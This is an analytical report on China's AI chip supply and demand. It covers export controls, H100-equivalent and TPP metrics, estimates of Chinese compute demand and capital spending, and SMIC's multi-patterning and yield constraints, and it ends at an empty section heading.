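# China's production of AI chips, its demand for them, and what foreign chip sales add to its computing power

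## AI chips, how computing power is counted, and the export controls

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller in the world, and Huawei is the largest designer in China. Chinese companies want more of these chips than Huawei and its domestic rivals can produce, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted what foreign suppliers may sell them. The restrictions cover finished chips and much of what a Chinese manufacturer would need to make its own. Some restricted chips reach China through smugglers, and some Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad. Nobody publishes a full count of any of this, so the available figures are estimates, which often disagree because they measure different things.

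### What is inside an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the finished package that a customer buys. From here on, it means the package. Each package holds one or more logic dies, which do the calculating, and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and feed it to the logic dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains this arrangement in its comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Memory makers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The stacks and the logic dies sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries thousands of fine copper connections. These connections are short and numerous, so data moves much faster than it would from memory elsewhere on a circuit board.

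Factories cannot make a logic die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want a more powerful chip put several dies in one package. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has one logic die and five HBM stacks. The H200 of 2024 has the same logic die with six stacks of newer memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Its successor, Blackwell, combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks.

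Different companies make the different parts. Nvidia and Huawei design chips but have contract manufacturers, called foundries, make the logic dies. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's, and SMIC in Shanghai makes Huawei's newer ones. Nvidia's HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, while CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is still building up its HBM production. A finished chip needs logic, memory and packaging, and whichever is scarcest limits how many chips a company can ship.

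### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

Engineers measure arithmetic speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). One teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations a second, and one petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand times that. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory in a second. The H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put its memory bandwidth at 3.3 trillion bytes a second. At these rates, the chip could perform about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A task that needs far fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time.

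Training a model takes a great many chips. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the model in large batches and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Each time a chip reads a weight from memory, it uses that weight in calculations on thousands of words, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training goes.

Running a finished model, called inference, has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token it has to reread the model's weights and a stored record of the text so far. For a single user, it does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it reads. Operators raise this ratio by serving many users together, but decode still tends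 to be limited by how fast the chip can read data from memory (its memory bandwidth) rather than by how fast it can calculate. IFP therefore treats memory bandwidth as the main determinant of inference performance, and processing power as the main determinant of training performance.

Large training runs also use thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually and sit idle when the links between them are slow. The speed of these links, called interconnect bandwidth, differs greatly between systems. Blablová and Rahman give 900 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's own links and 64 for a common industry standard.

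### Putting different chips on one scale

Compute is the computing power available for AI, calculated as the number of chips times the performance of each. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considers this total the best single measure of what a country's AI hardware industry can produce. Every chip has several performance figures, so an analyst must choose one before calculating the total.

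A chip's rated speed depends partly on the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed but makes the results less exact. The H100, a Hopper chip, reaches 989 TFLOPS at FP16 and 1,979 at FP8. Hopper chips cannot calculate in FP4, so comparing a Blackwell chip's FP4 speed with a Hopper chip's FP8 speed overstates the newer chip's advantage unless the user's model runs in FP4.

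The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, fixes the format at 8 bits, on the ground that the major laboratories now use it widely for both training and inference, and calculates:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Both speeds are "dense" figures, which exclude the speedup some chips can get from skipping zeros. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, has a peak of 1 PFLOPS at FP8. Dividing that by the H100's 1.979 PFLOPS gives 0.505, so each 950DT counts as about half an H100e, and 100,000 of them count as about 50,000 H100e. Huawei's older Ascend 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by the H100's FP16 speed instead.

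American export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, defines TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the dense speed on the datasheet multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that runs at 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that runs at 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

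Multiplying by the bit length cancels most of the gain from a shorter format, so TPP and H100e give similar ratios for most chips. Blackwell is an exception. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, three times its FP8 speed rather than the expected double, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s in H100e and about 3.4 by TPP. Comparing FP4 speeds directly with FP8 speeds, without adjusting for bit length, makes a larger difference. IFP estimated that, with no chip exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much AI compute produced in 2026 as China if Blackwells were counted at FP8, and 49 times as much if the same chips were counted at FP4.

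### What an H100e figure leaves out

The calculation does not include memory. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e, even though its extra memory makes it better at inference.

The H20 is a more serious case. Nvidia designed it for China, cutting the arithmetic speed to fit American limits while keeping the memory fast. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese buyers purchased about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025. At roughly 0.15 H100e each, they add only 224,000 H100e to China's total. But ChinaTalk also considers the H20 arguably more powerful than an H100 for serving inference. If that is right, H100e understates the H20's inference capacity by a factor of six or seven. The correction would be smaller for users with long prompts, because prefill depends on arithmetic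 speed, which is low on the H20. No single conversion factor works for both training and inference, and a total in H100e is closer to a measure of training capacity than of how many users a country's chips can serve.

Adding up H100e also treats ten slow chips as equivalent to one chip ten times as fast, although using more chips means more traffic between them, and each chip spends a larger share of its time waiting. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has defended something like this equivalence, calling AI "a parallel computing problem" and asking why China could not simply use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that a single total is an incomplete measure of computing power. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's programming tools are much less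 mature.

The unit is still useful because the peak speed of most chips is public or can be estimated, whereas nobody has measured real performance across every chip model and every kind of work.

### New chips, installed chips and rented chips

A figure in H100e can refer to a flow, meaning the chips that a company makes or a country acquires in a year, or to a stock, meaning all the chips it has accumulated. Analysts usually estimate the stock by adding up past flows. This total can be slightly higher than the amount in use, because a delivered chip may wait months for a data centre and Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. Epoch AI expects this omission to matter little while sales grow so fast.

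Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide at more than 15 million H100e, and ChinaTalk later cited an Epoch AI figure of 20 million. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the latest twelve months will always account for about 60% of all computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). A country that stopped receiving new chips would therefore lose more than half its share of the world's computing power within a year.

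A Chinese company can own chips in China or use chips in another country, such as Malaysia, over a network, which is known as remote access. The owner of a rented chip, or a government, can end that access. Under American rules as of late 2025, McGuire notes, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips through the cloud but could not own and operate them. Estimates of "China's compute" depend heavily on whether they include remote access. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, includes about 1 million from remote access, with the rest coming from legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic chips.

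ChinaTalk concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Both can be true because ChinaTalk counts several years of chips from every source, including many Nvidia chips, while Epoch AI compares one year's output at two companies.

### The export controls up to the end of 2024

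Under American controls on AI hardware, a company must apply to BIS for a licence to export a listed item to China. Under the 2023 rule, officials reviewing applications for advanced chips had to start from a presumption of denial.

BIS issued the first broad set of controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a design from 2020, and the computers that contain them. They also covered machines for making advanced chips. The rule restricted a chip only if it met thresholds for both arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia was still able to sell Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips.

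In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping the interconnect test and relying on TPP. The new rule covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, just below the A100's 4,992. It set lower thresholds of 2,400 and 1,600 for data-centre chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Without a density test, a supplier could have sold small, efficient chips for the buyer to combine in large numbers. The rule also extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China. It blocked sales of the A800 and H800 to China, and Nvidia turned to the H20, which went on sale in February 2024 by Epoch AI's dates. At 0.15 H100e, the H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, so Nvidia had designed it to fall just under the 2,400 threshold.

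Controls on chip manufacturing developed alongside those on chip sales. On the day it published the new chip thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a companion rule on chipmaking tools, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Allied governments also restrict these tools, and their cooperation matters because the Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of the advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. American rules also bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made at foreign foundries such as TSMC. Enforcement has been imperfect. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another Chinese firm, Sophgo.

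The United States added HBM to its export controls last, in December 2024. Until then Chinese companies could still buy it abroad as a separate component, and they stockpiled it in the months before the change. The controls then covered finished chips, foundries, chipmaking tools and memory. American policy on the H20 and H200 changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made H200-class chips eligible for case-by-case license review, with limits on memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

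## How much AI computing power Chinese companies want

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so their purchases are a poor guide to what they want. "Demand" can also mean three very different quantities. Workload demand is the compute required for Chinese companies' current services and training runs. Market demand is what those companies would buy at today's prices if sellers could fill every order. Unrestricted demand is what they would buy if they could order any chip, including Nvidia's newest, in any number and at the prices buyers elsewhere pay.

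During a shortage, sales figures measure none of these. If Chinese companies want a million chips at the going price and suppliers have 600,000, sales come to 600,000, just as they would if the companies wanted three million. If suppliers then raise prices until no one is waiting for chips, sales equal market demand again, but only because some buyers have given up. A count of workloads is also closer to a minimum than to a measure of what companies would like to do, because a company without enough chips trains smaller models, restricts free use or delays a product.

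### Counting the workloads

In 2026, ChinaTalk estimated how much AI computing power China needs, acknowledging that parts of the estimate were guesswork. It first estimated that China would need about 237,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for inference if every chip ran constantly.

The largest source of demand, about 50,000 H100e, is businesses whose own software sends requests to AI models. ChinaTalk based this estimate on American data. OpenAI disclosed that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year, and that roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, that usage requires at least 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk added rough allowances for Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, then assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones. Its plausible range is 20,000 to 70,000. Recommendation systems in shopping and video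 apps account for another 30,000 H100e, and surveillance, military and industrial systems for 45,000, which is ChinaTalk's least certain estimate. Some 300 million casual chatbot users, each sending a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

To estimate the demand for training, ChinaTalk started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, and raised the figure by half because it suspected that Chinese labs understate their compute. It then assumed that each of five large labs does several such runs a year, and added smaller labs, state bodies, video models and driving simulation. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months of the year at 80% utilization supplies 2,336 hours per chip, so the work needs about 128,000 H100e.

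The total follows in three steps:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e installed

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e in all

The 55% allows for inference chips being idle at night, waiting for data or kept free for sudden peaks. The 20%, "whole-fleet utilization", allows for chips in transit, new clusters that are not yet fully running, training chips between runs, and reserves.

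### Why the last step is weak

ChinaTalk took the 20% from conversations and from the range that other analysts use, and nobody has measured it. The total depends heavily on this figure. At 10% the total is 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. The uncertainty about inference chips matters much less, since changing the 55% to anything between 40% and 70% gives a total between 2.3 and 3.6 million.

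Dividing the 558,000 by 20% also seems to count some idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines whole-fleet utilization as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle overnight and training chips that are idle between runs. On average, about 271,000 chips would be in use at any moment: 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours of a year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

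The 2.8 million figure could be correct if the 20% were the share of chips in service, but it is hard to believe that companies complaining of a shortage have 80% of their chips out of service. Delivery delays could explain only part of that 80%. If China's stock grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the pace Epoch AI found for worldwide sales, chips bought in the latest six months would make up about 37% of the total.

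ChinaTalk's separate count of China's chips came to almost the same number, and the two writers did not compare results until both had finished. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million would have matched most plausible counts. I put more weight on the 558,000 figure as a rough minimum for what Chinese workloads needed at the time.

ChinaTalk also projected demand to the end of 2026 by multiplying the number of inference chips by two, five or ten and keeping the number of training chips unchanged. The fivefold increase matches its figure for yearly growth in global token use. ChinaTalk published these projections only for 20% utilization, and the other columns below apply the same formula.

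| Growth in inference | Total at 10% utilization | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 million H100e | 2.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 2× | 9.9 million | 4.9 million | 3.3 million |
| 5× | 22.8 million | 11.4 million | 7.6 million |
| 10× | 44.4 million | 22.2 million | 14.8 million |

ChinaTalk considers its highest projection, about 22 million, unlikely by the end of 2026 because it would roughly equal the world's entire stock at the time of writing.

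These projections assume that each chip will keep producing tokens at the same rate, but usage at Tencent, the owner of WeChat, suggests that this assumption is unsafe. *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026), an account of Tencent's results by the Chinese technology site 智东西, reports that the company's AI product WorkBuddy was handling more than 100 trillion tokens a day by early November 2026. At ChinaTalk's rate for business customers, WorkBuddy alone would need 5.2 million H100e, nearly twice the estimated national stock. Even at the much higher rate implied by ChinaTalk's figure for casual users, about 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, it would need some 330,000 H100e, more than the estimate for all Chinese inference.

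Some of the difference must be real growth, but much of it probably comes from smaller models and from software that reuses earlier calculations when the same text recurs. Token output can therefore rise fivefold without a fivefold rise in chips. Tencent's managers told analysts that domestic chips now produce far more tokens than they had imagined a year earlier, according to *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026), a report of the call by the Chinese financial paper 第一财经.

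### Orders and sold-out chips

Market evidence can indicate what companies would buy, but it seldom includes quantities. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in late August that Huawei had no more 910Cs to sell and that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. The sellout alone is weak evidence of high demand, because Huawei was moving to its newer Ascend 950 series and may have been making fewer 910Cs.

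Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to work faster and make more, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Huawei has a commercial reason to tell customers that its chips are scarce. But Xu also said that the company had no plans for a general push into foreign markets, and a company with chips to spare would be unlikely to hold back from those. Prices for Chinese AI chips also rose over the same months. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026), a market research report from June, found that the gap between demand and supply was still widening.

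Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips. Counted as one H100-equivalent (H100e) each, those chips would have added about 70% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total AI computing power. Orders are weaker evidence of demand than purchases, because buyers who expect a supplier to ration chips have a reason to ask for more than they need, and they can often cancel.

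H200 shipments under the American licences brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, according to 虎嗅网's account of the company's August report, and Nvidia did not sell all the chips it had permission to sell. Nvidia explained that it could hardly offer a competitive chip that both governments would approve for wide sale in China, so the unsold chips don't necessarily show weak demand. The orders and the low sales are therefore compatible, but neither figure measures market demand.

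### What the largest buyers spend

Tencent's capital spending (capex), which covers lasting assets such as data centres and the chips in them, reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the amount a year earlier. Capex at Alibaba, which owns China's largest cloud business, rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports both figures.

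Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter rose more than 500% from a year earlier, exceeding the 55.4 billion yuan analysts had expected, according to *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026), a summary of the results by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Capital expenditure for the first nine months was 166.2 billion yuan, up 179%, according to the same summary. 智东西 calculates from the cash-flow figures that Tencent also had about 86 billion yuan of advance payments for computing power in the third quarter. Buyers who pay this much in advance are usually worried about supply.

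ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not publish accounts, so its figures come from unnamed sources. By May it had raised its 2026 budget by at least 25% and set aside a larger share for domestic chips, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). By August it was considering spending $70 billion in 2026, more than twice what it spent in 2025, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by the Chinese technology site 鞭牛士 in *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, according to the same report.

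If Tencent's fourth quarter matches its third, Alibaba's whole year runs at the pace of its last two reported quarters, and ByteDance does spend $70 billion, the three will spend about $140 billion in 2026. The four American companies would then outspend them about five to one. In December 2025, McGuire put the American lead at seven to one for a slightly different group of companies. Chinese spending has not stagnated since then, contrary to a Goldman Sachs projection he cited, in which it stayed largely stagnant and the American lead reached nine to one by 2027.

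Computing power has probably grown more slowly than spending. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba attributed part of its spending increase to more expensive chip components and part to ordinary processors for AI agents. Tencent's spending total includes land, offices and intellectual property. Price also affects when companies buy. Tencent expects its cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects similar equipment to cost much less by 2028. If prices were lower, Chinese companies would presumably want more computing power now.

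### Missing chips or weaker revenue

McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies spend little because they cannot get large quantities of AI chips. They may instead earn less from AI and so be unable to justify spending more. In that case, selling more foreign chips to China would increase its computing power much less than if chip supply were the main limit.

Revenue does not seem to have limited spending in 2026, since spending did not follow revenue and companies did not cut back when cash ran short. Tencent's capex grew more than sixfold in a quarter when its revenue grew by 8%. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan, and Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion. ByteDance, at least, could also borrow easily. It sought a loan of $20 billion, banks offered more than $30 billion, and it took $29.6 billion, according to *ByteDance raises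 $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026).

Alibaba's reaction to a loss of supply supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to data centres in several countries where Chinese companies rent compute, and for large data centres that offer those companies substantial computing power. Within days, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changes in governments' rules on compute might lead the company to lower its long-term construction targets and total investment, 饶 reports. He also expected cloud revenue growth to slow from a recent 53% to between 30% and 45% the following year, citing the export rules and uncertain supply. A chip shortage can therefore cause weak revenue, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

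Chinese companies have earned little from AI so far. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) in the third quarter. Its AI laboratory and applications, which it reports separately from its cloud business, took in 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion. Tencent's new AI products reduced its operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan. ByteDance's net profit for the first half of 2026 fell to $20 billion although revenue rose by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

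The three companies together earn about $90 billion a year at their latest rates, excluding Alibaba's large investment gains. That is well below the $140 billion they are on course to spend. Wu has said that AI computing equipment pays for itself within three years. If lenders believe him, the companies can keep spending more than they earn for some time. Even then, they seem unlikely to come near $725 billion.

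Most likely, chips limit what the largest Chinese companies spend now, and with unlimited chips they would spend more but still much less than their American rivals. McGuire's explanation is right about the immediate constraint but too simple to explain the whole spending gap.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

DeepSeek has said repeatedly that access to compute is its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. DeepSeek trails its American rivals, so it has some reason to blame its hardware. Tencent's admission is harder to dismiss, because Lau was giving investors bad news. He told them that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train, and said of the new restrictions, "It sets everyone back in China." According to 第一财经, he explained that Chinese companies could now rent less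 advanced compute abroad and build less of it themselves.

On the same call, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that the restrictions had no visible effect on the cloud business because it mainly runs inference. Ganglani quotes him as saying that a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips could handle that work. These claims were the reassuring part of Tencent's message, so they deserve more caution, but they are consistent with the rise in tokens per chip that the company described.

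Alibaba is more optimistic about training, though reports of Wu's remarks differ. Ganglani quotes him as saying that the current chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, can already support training very large models. According to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, he expects them to fully support it by the first quarter of 2027. In both reports, large supplies are still to come. Wu expects T-Head's production to increase in 2027 or 2028, which he says will give Alibaba more control over how quickly it develops new models.

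ChinaTalk similarly distinguished training from inference. Chinese developers need their best chips, such as Nvidia's H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training, so the country may have ample compute for inference and still be slow to train its next models. A company in that position could have many underused weaker chips and still want every H200 it could get.

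## Making the logic dies

Every logic die is made on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across with room for dozens of large dies or hundreds of small ones. SMIC processes most of the wafers for China's own AI chips. Its output of working dies depends on how many advanced wafers it starts each month, how many of those go to AI chips rather than phone chips, and what share of the dies work. All these numbers are uncertain, and analysts disagree about whether logic dies still limit Chinese chip production.

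### From wafer to finished chip

To build one layer of a die, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it through a mask and washes away part of the film. It then etches the uncovered areas or deposits material in them. The first layers form the transistors, and later ones form the wires that connect them. After the last layer, the factory tests the dies, saws the wafer apart and sends the good dies to a packaging plant, which mounts them beside the memory.

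JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to finish a wafer for Huawei's Ascend 910C, and that packaging and assembly take another two, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* compares these eight months with about three at TSMC, but that figure seems to cover only the wafer. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a comparable wafer and 30 to 60 days for advanced packaging, so a fairer comparison is eight months for the 910C against four or five at TSMC.

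A long production time does not in itself reduce monthly output. A factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month finishes about 20,000 a month, whether each takes three months or six. But new capacity takes longer to produce chips that customers can buy. A wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 would become finished chips in January 2027. Engineers also wait longer to learn whether a change to the process has raised the yield.

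### Printing fine patterns without EUV

TSMC, Samsung and Intel print the finest features of their newest chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* explains that export bans have kept EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nm. One DUV exposure can print parallel lines that repeat about every 80 nm, but SMIC's newest process, N+3, needs some lines to repeat every 32 nm.

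SMIC makes closely spaced lines by multi-patterning. It prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. Because each line had film on both sides, the remaining film forms twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process gives four times as many lines as the original pattern.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined cross-sections of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes on N+3. The wires in the lowest layer repeat every 32.5 nm, which requires quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, require double patterning, and most of the higher layers are coarse enough to print in one exposure. TSMC's N6 process, which has a similar density, does not need quadruple patterning for its wiring.

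With quadruple patterning, SMIC has reached about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6. But the method takes more masks and more rounds of coating and etching, and each pattern has to line up almost perfectly with the ones beneath it. Every extra step costs money, takes machine time and can ruin a die.

Estimates of SMIC's extra cost are poor. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated a claim that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and yield a third as many good chips. The same sources expected Huawei to make the 910C on that process, but Huawei used an older 7 nm process, so the sources' cost estimate deserves little weight.

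Multi-patterning probably explains only part of the slow production. 3DTested points out that TSMC's first 7 nm process also relied on DUV alone and was much faster, so SMIC may also have too few of the better machines or run them less efficiently. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could fit about 20% more transistors into the same area, but it will be harder to manufacture because at least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning.

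### Why large dies fail more often

A single defect, such as a particle or a misaligned wire, can stop a die from working. If defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square millimetre, a die of area A has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is the yield, Y:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Kirin phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. Solving 0.70 = exp(−137 × D) gives a defect density, D, of 0.0026 per square millimetre, or one defect for every 384 square millimetres. The table applies that defect rate to larger dies and gives an estimate of how many dies fit on a wafer, allowing for the incomplete ones around the edge.

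| Die | Area | Yield | Dies on a wafer | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

The 910C and the 950 each contain two logic dies. At this defect rate, SMIC gets enough working dies from a wafer for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 has 40% less logic silicon than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies still yields slightly more than twice as much working silicon.

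Epoch AI considers this the likely reason that Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whose yields are much better, whereas the 950 depends far more on SMIC. Huawei's roadmap showed the 2026 chip as less powerful than the 910C, and McGuire had suggested that Chinese factories might be struggling to make high-performing chips in quantity. The two explanations are compatible, since poor yields on large dies would be a good reason to accept a weaker chip and make more of them. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also predicts that smaller dies, combined with advanced packaging, will give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

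The formula underestimates how many AI dies are usable. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without defects than if they were scattered randomly. An AI logic die also repeats the same computing core many times, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die in a slower product. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, could salvage some of its failed dies this way.

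Published yields for the 910C are higher than 18%. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield near 40% and a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Three months later TechNode (2025) reported an estimate of about 30% from the securities firm Mizuho. Morgan Stanley also expected a 30% yield for SMIC's AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Bloomberg reported a yield of only about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies.

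A process that yields 30% on a 665-square-millimetre die would yield about 49% on a 400-square-millimetre die, and one that yields 40% on the larger die would yield 58% on the smaller. The smaller die therefore keeps much of its advantage at any of these yields.

Packaging causes further losses. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* describes a report by the think tank CSIS that Huawei might have enough dies for a million 910Cs but would end up with only about 750,000. People quoted in *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, said the difficulty of joining two dies in one package partly explained Huawei's persistent shortage in 2025.

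### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what SMIC can produce, because TSMC made many of the dies in Taiwan. American sanctions had barred TSMC from working for Huawei since 2020, so Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, another Chinese chip company, which passed it to TSMC as its own, according to TechSpot, citing Reuters. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after learning that the die matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910 series. By April 2025 the US Commerce Department was investigating, and TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more, the South China Morning Post reported.

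American officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher who tracks Chinese AI, put the number at almost 3 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at more than 2.9 million.

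Either stockpile is large compared with Huawei's shipments. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million could have covered both years without any dies from SMIC, and one of 2 million could have covered about three-quarters of the total.

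To replace 2.9 million dies at a 30% yield, SMIC would have to process about 120,000 wafers, or 10,000 a month for a year. Morgan Stanley expected it to make only 7,000 a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips. Huawei's move to domestic dies therefore required SMIC to increase production substantially. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months.

### How many advanced wafers China can make

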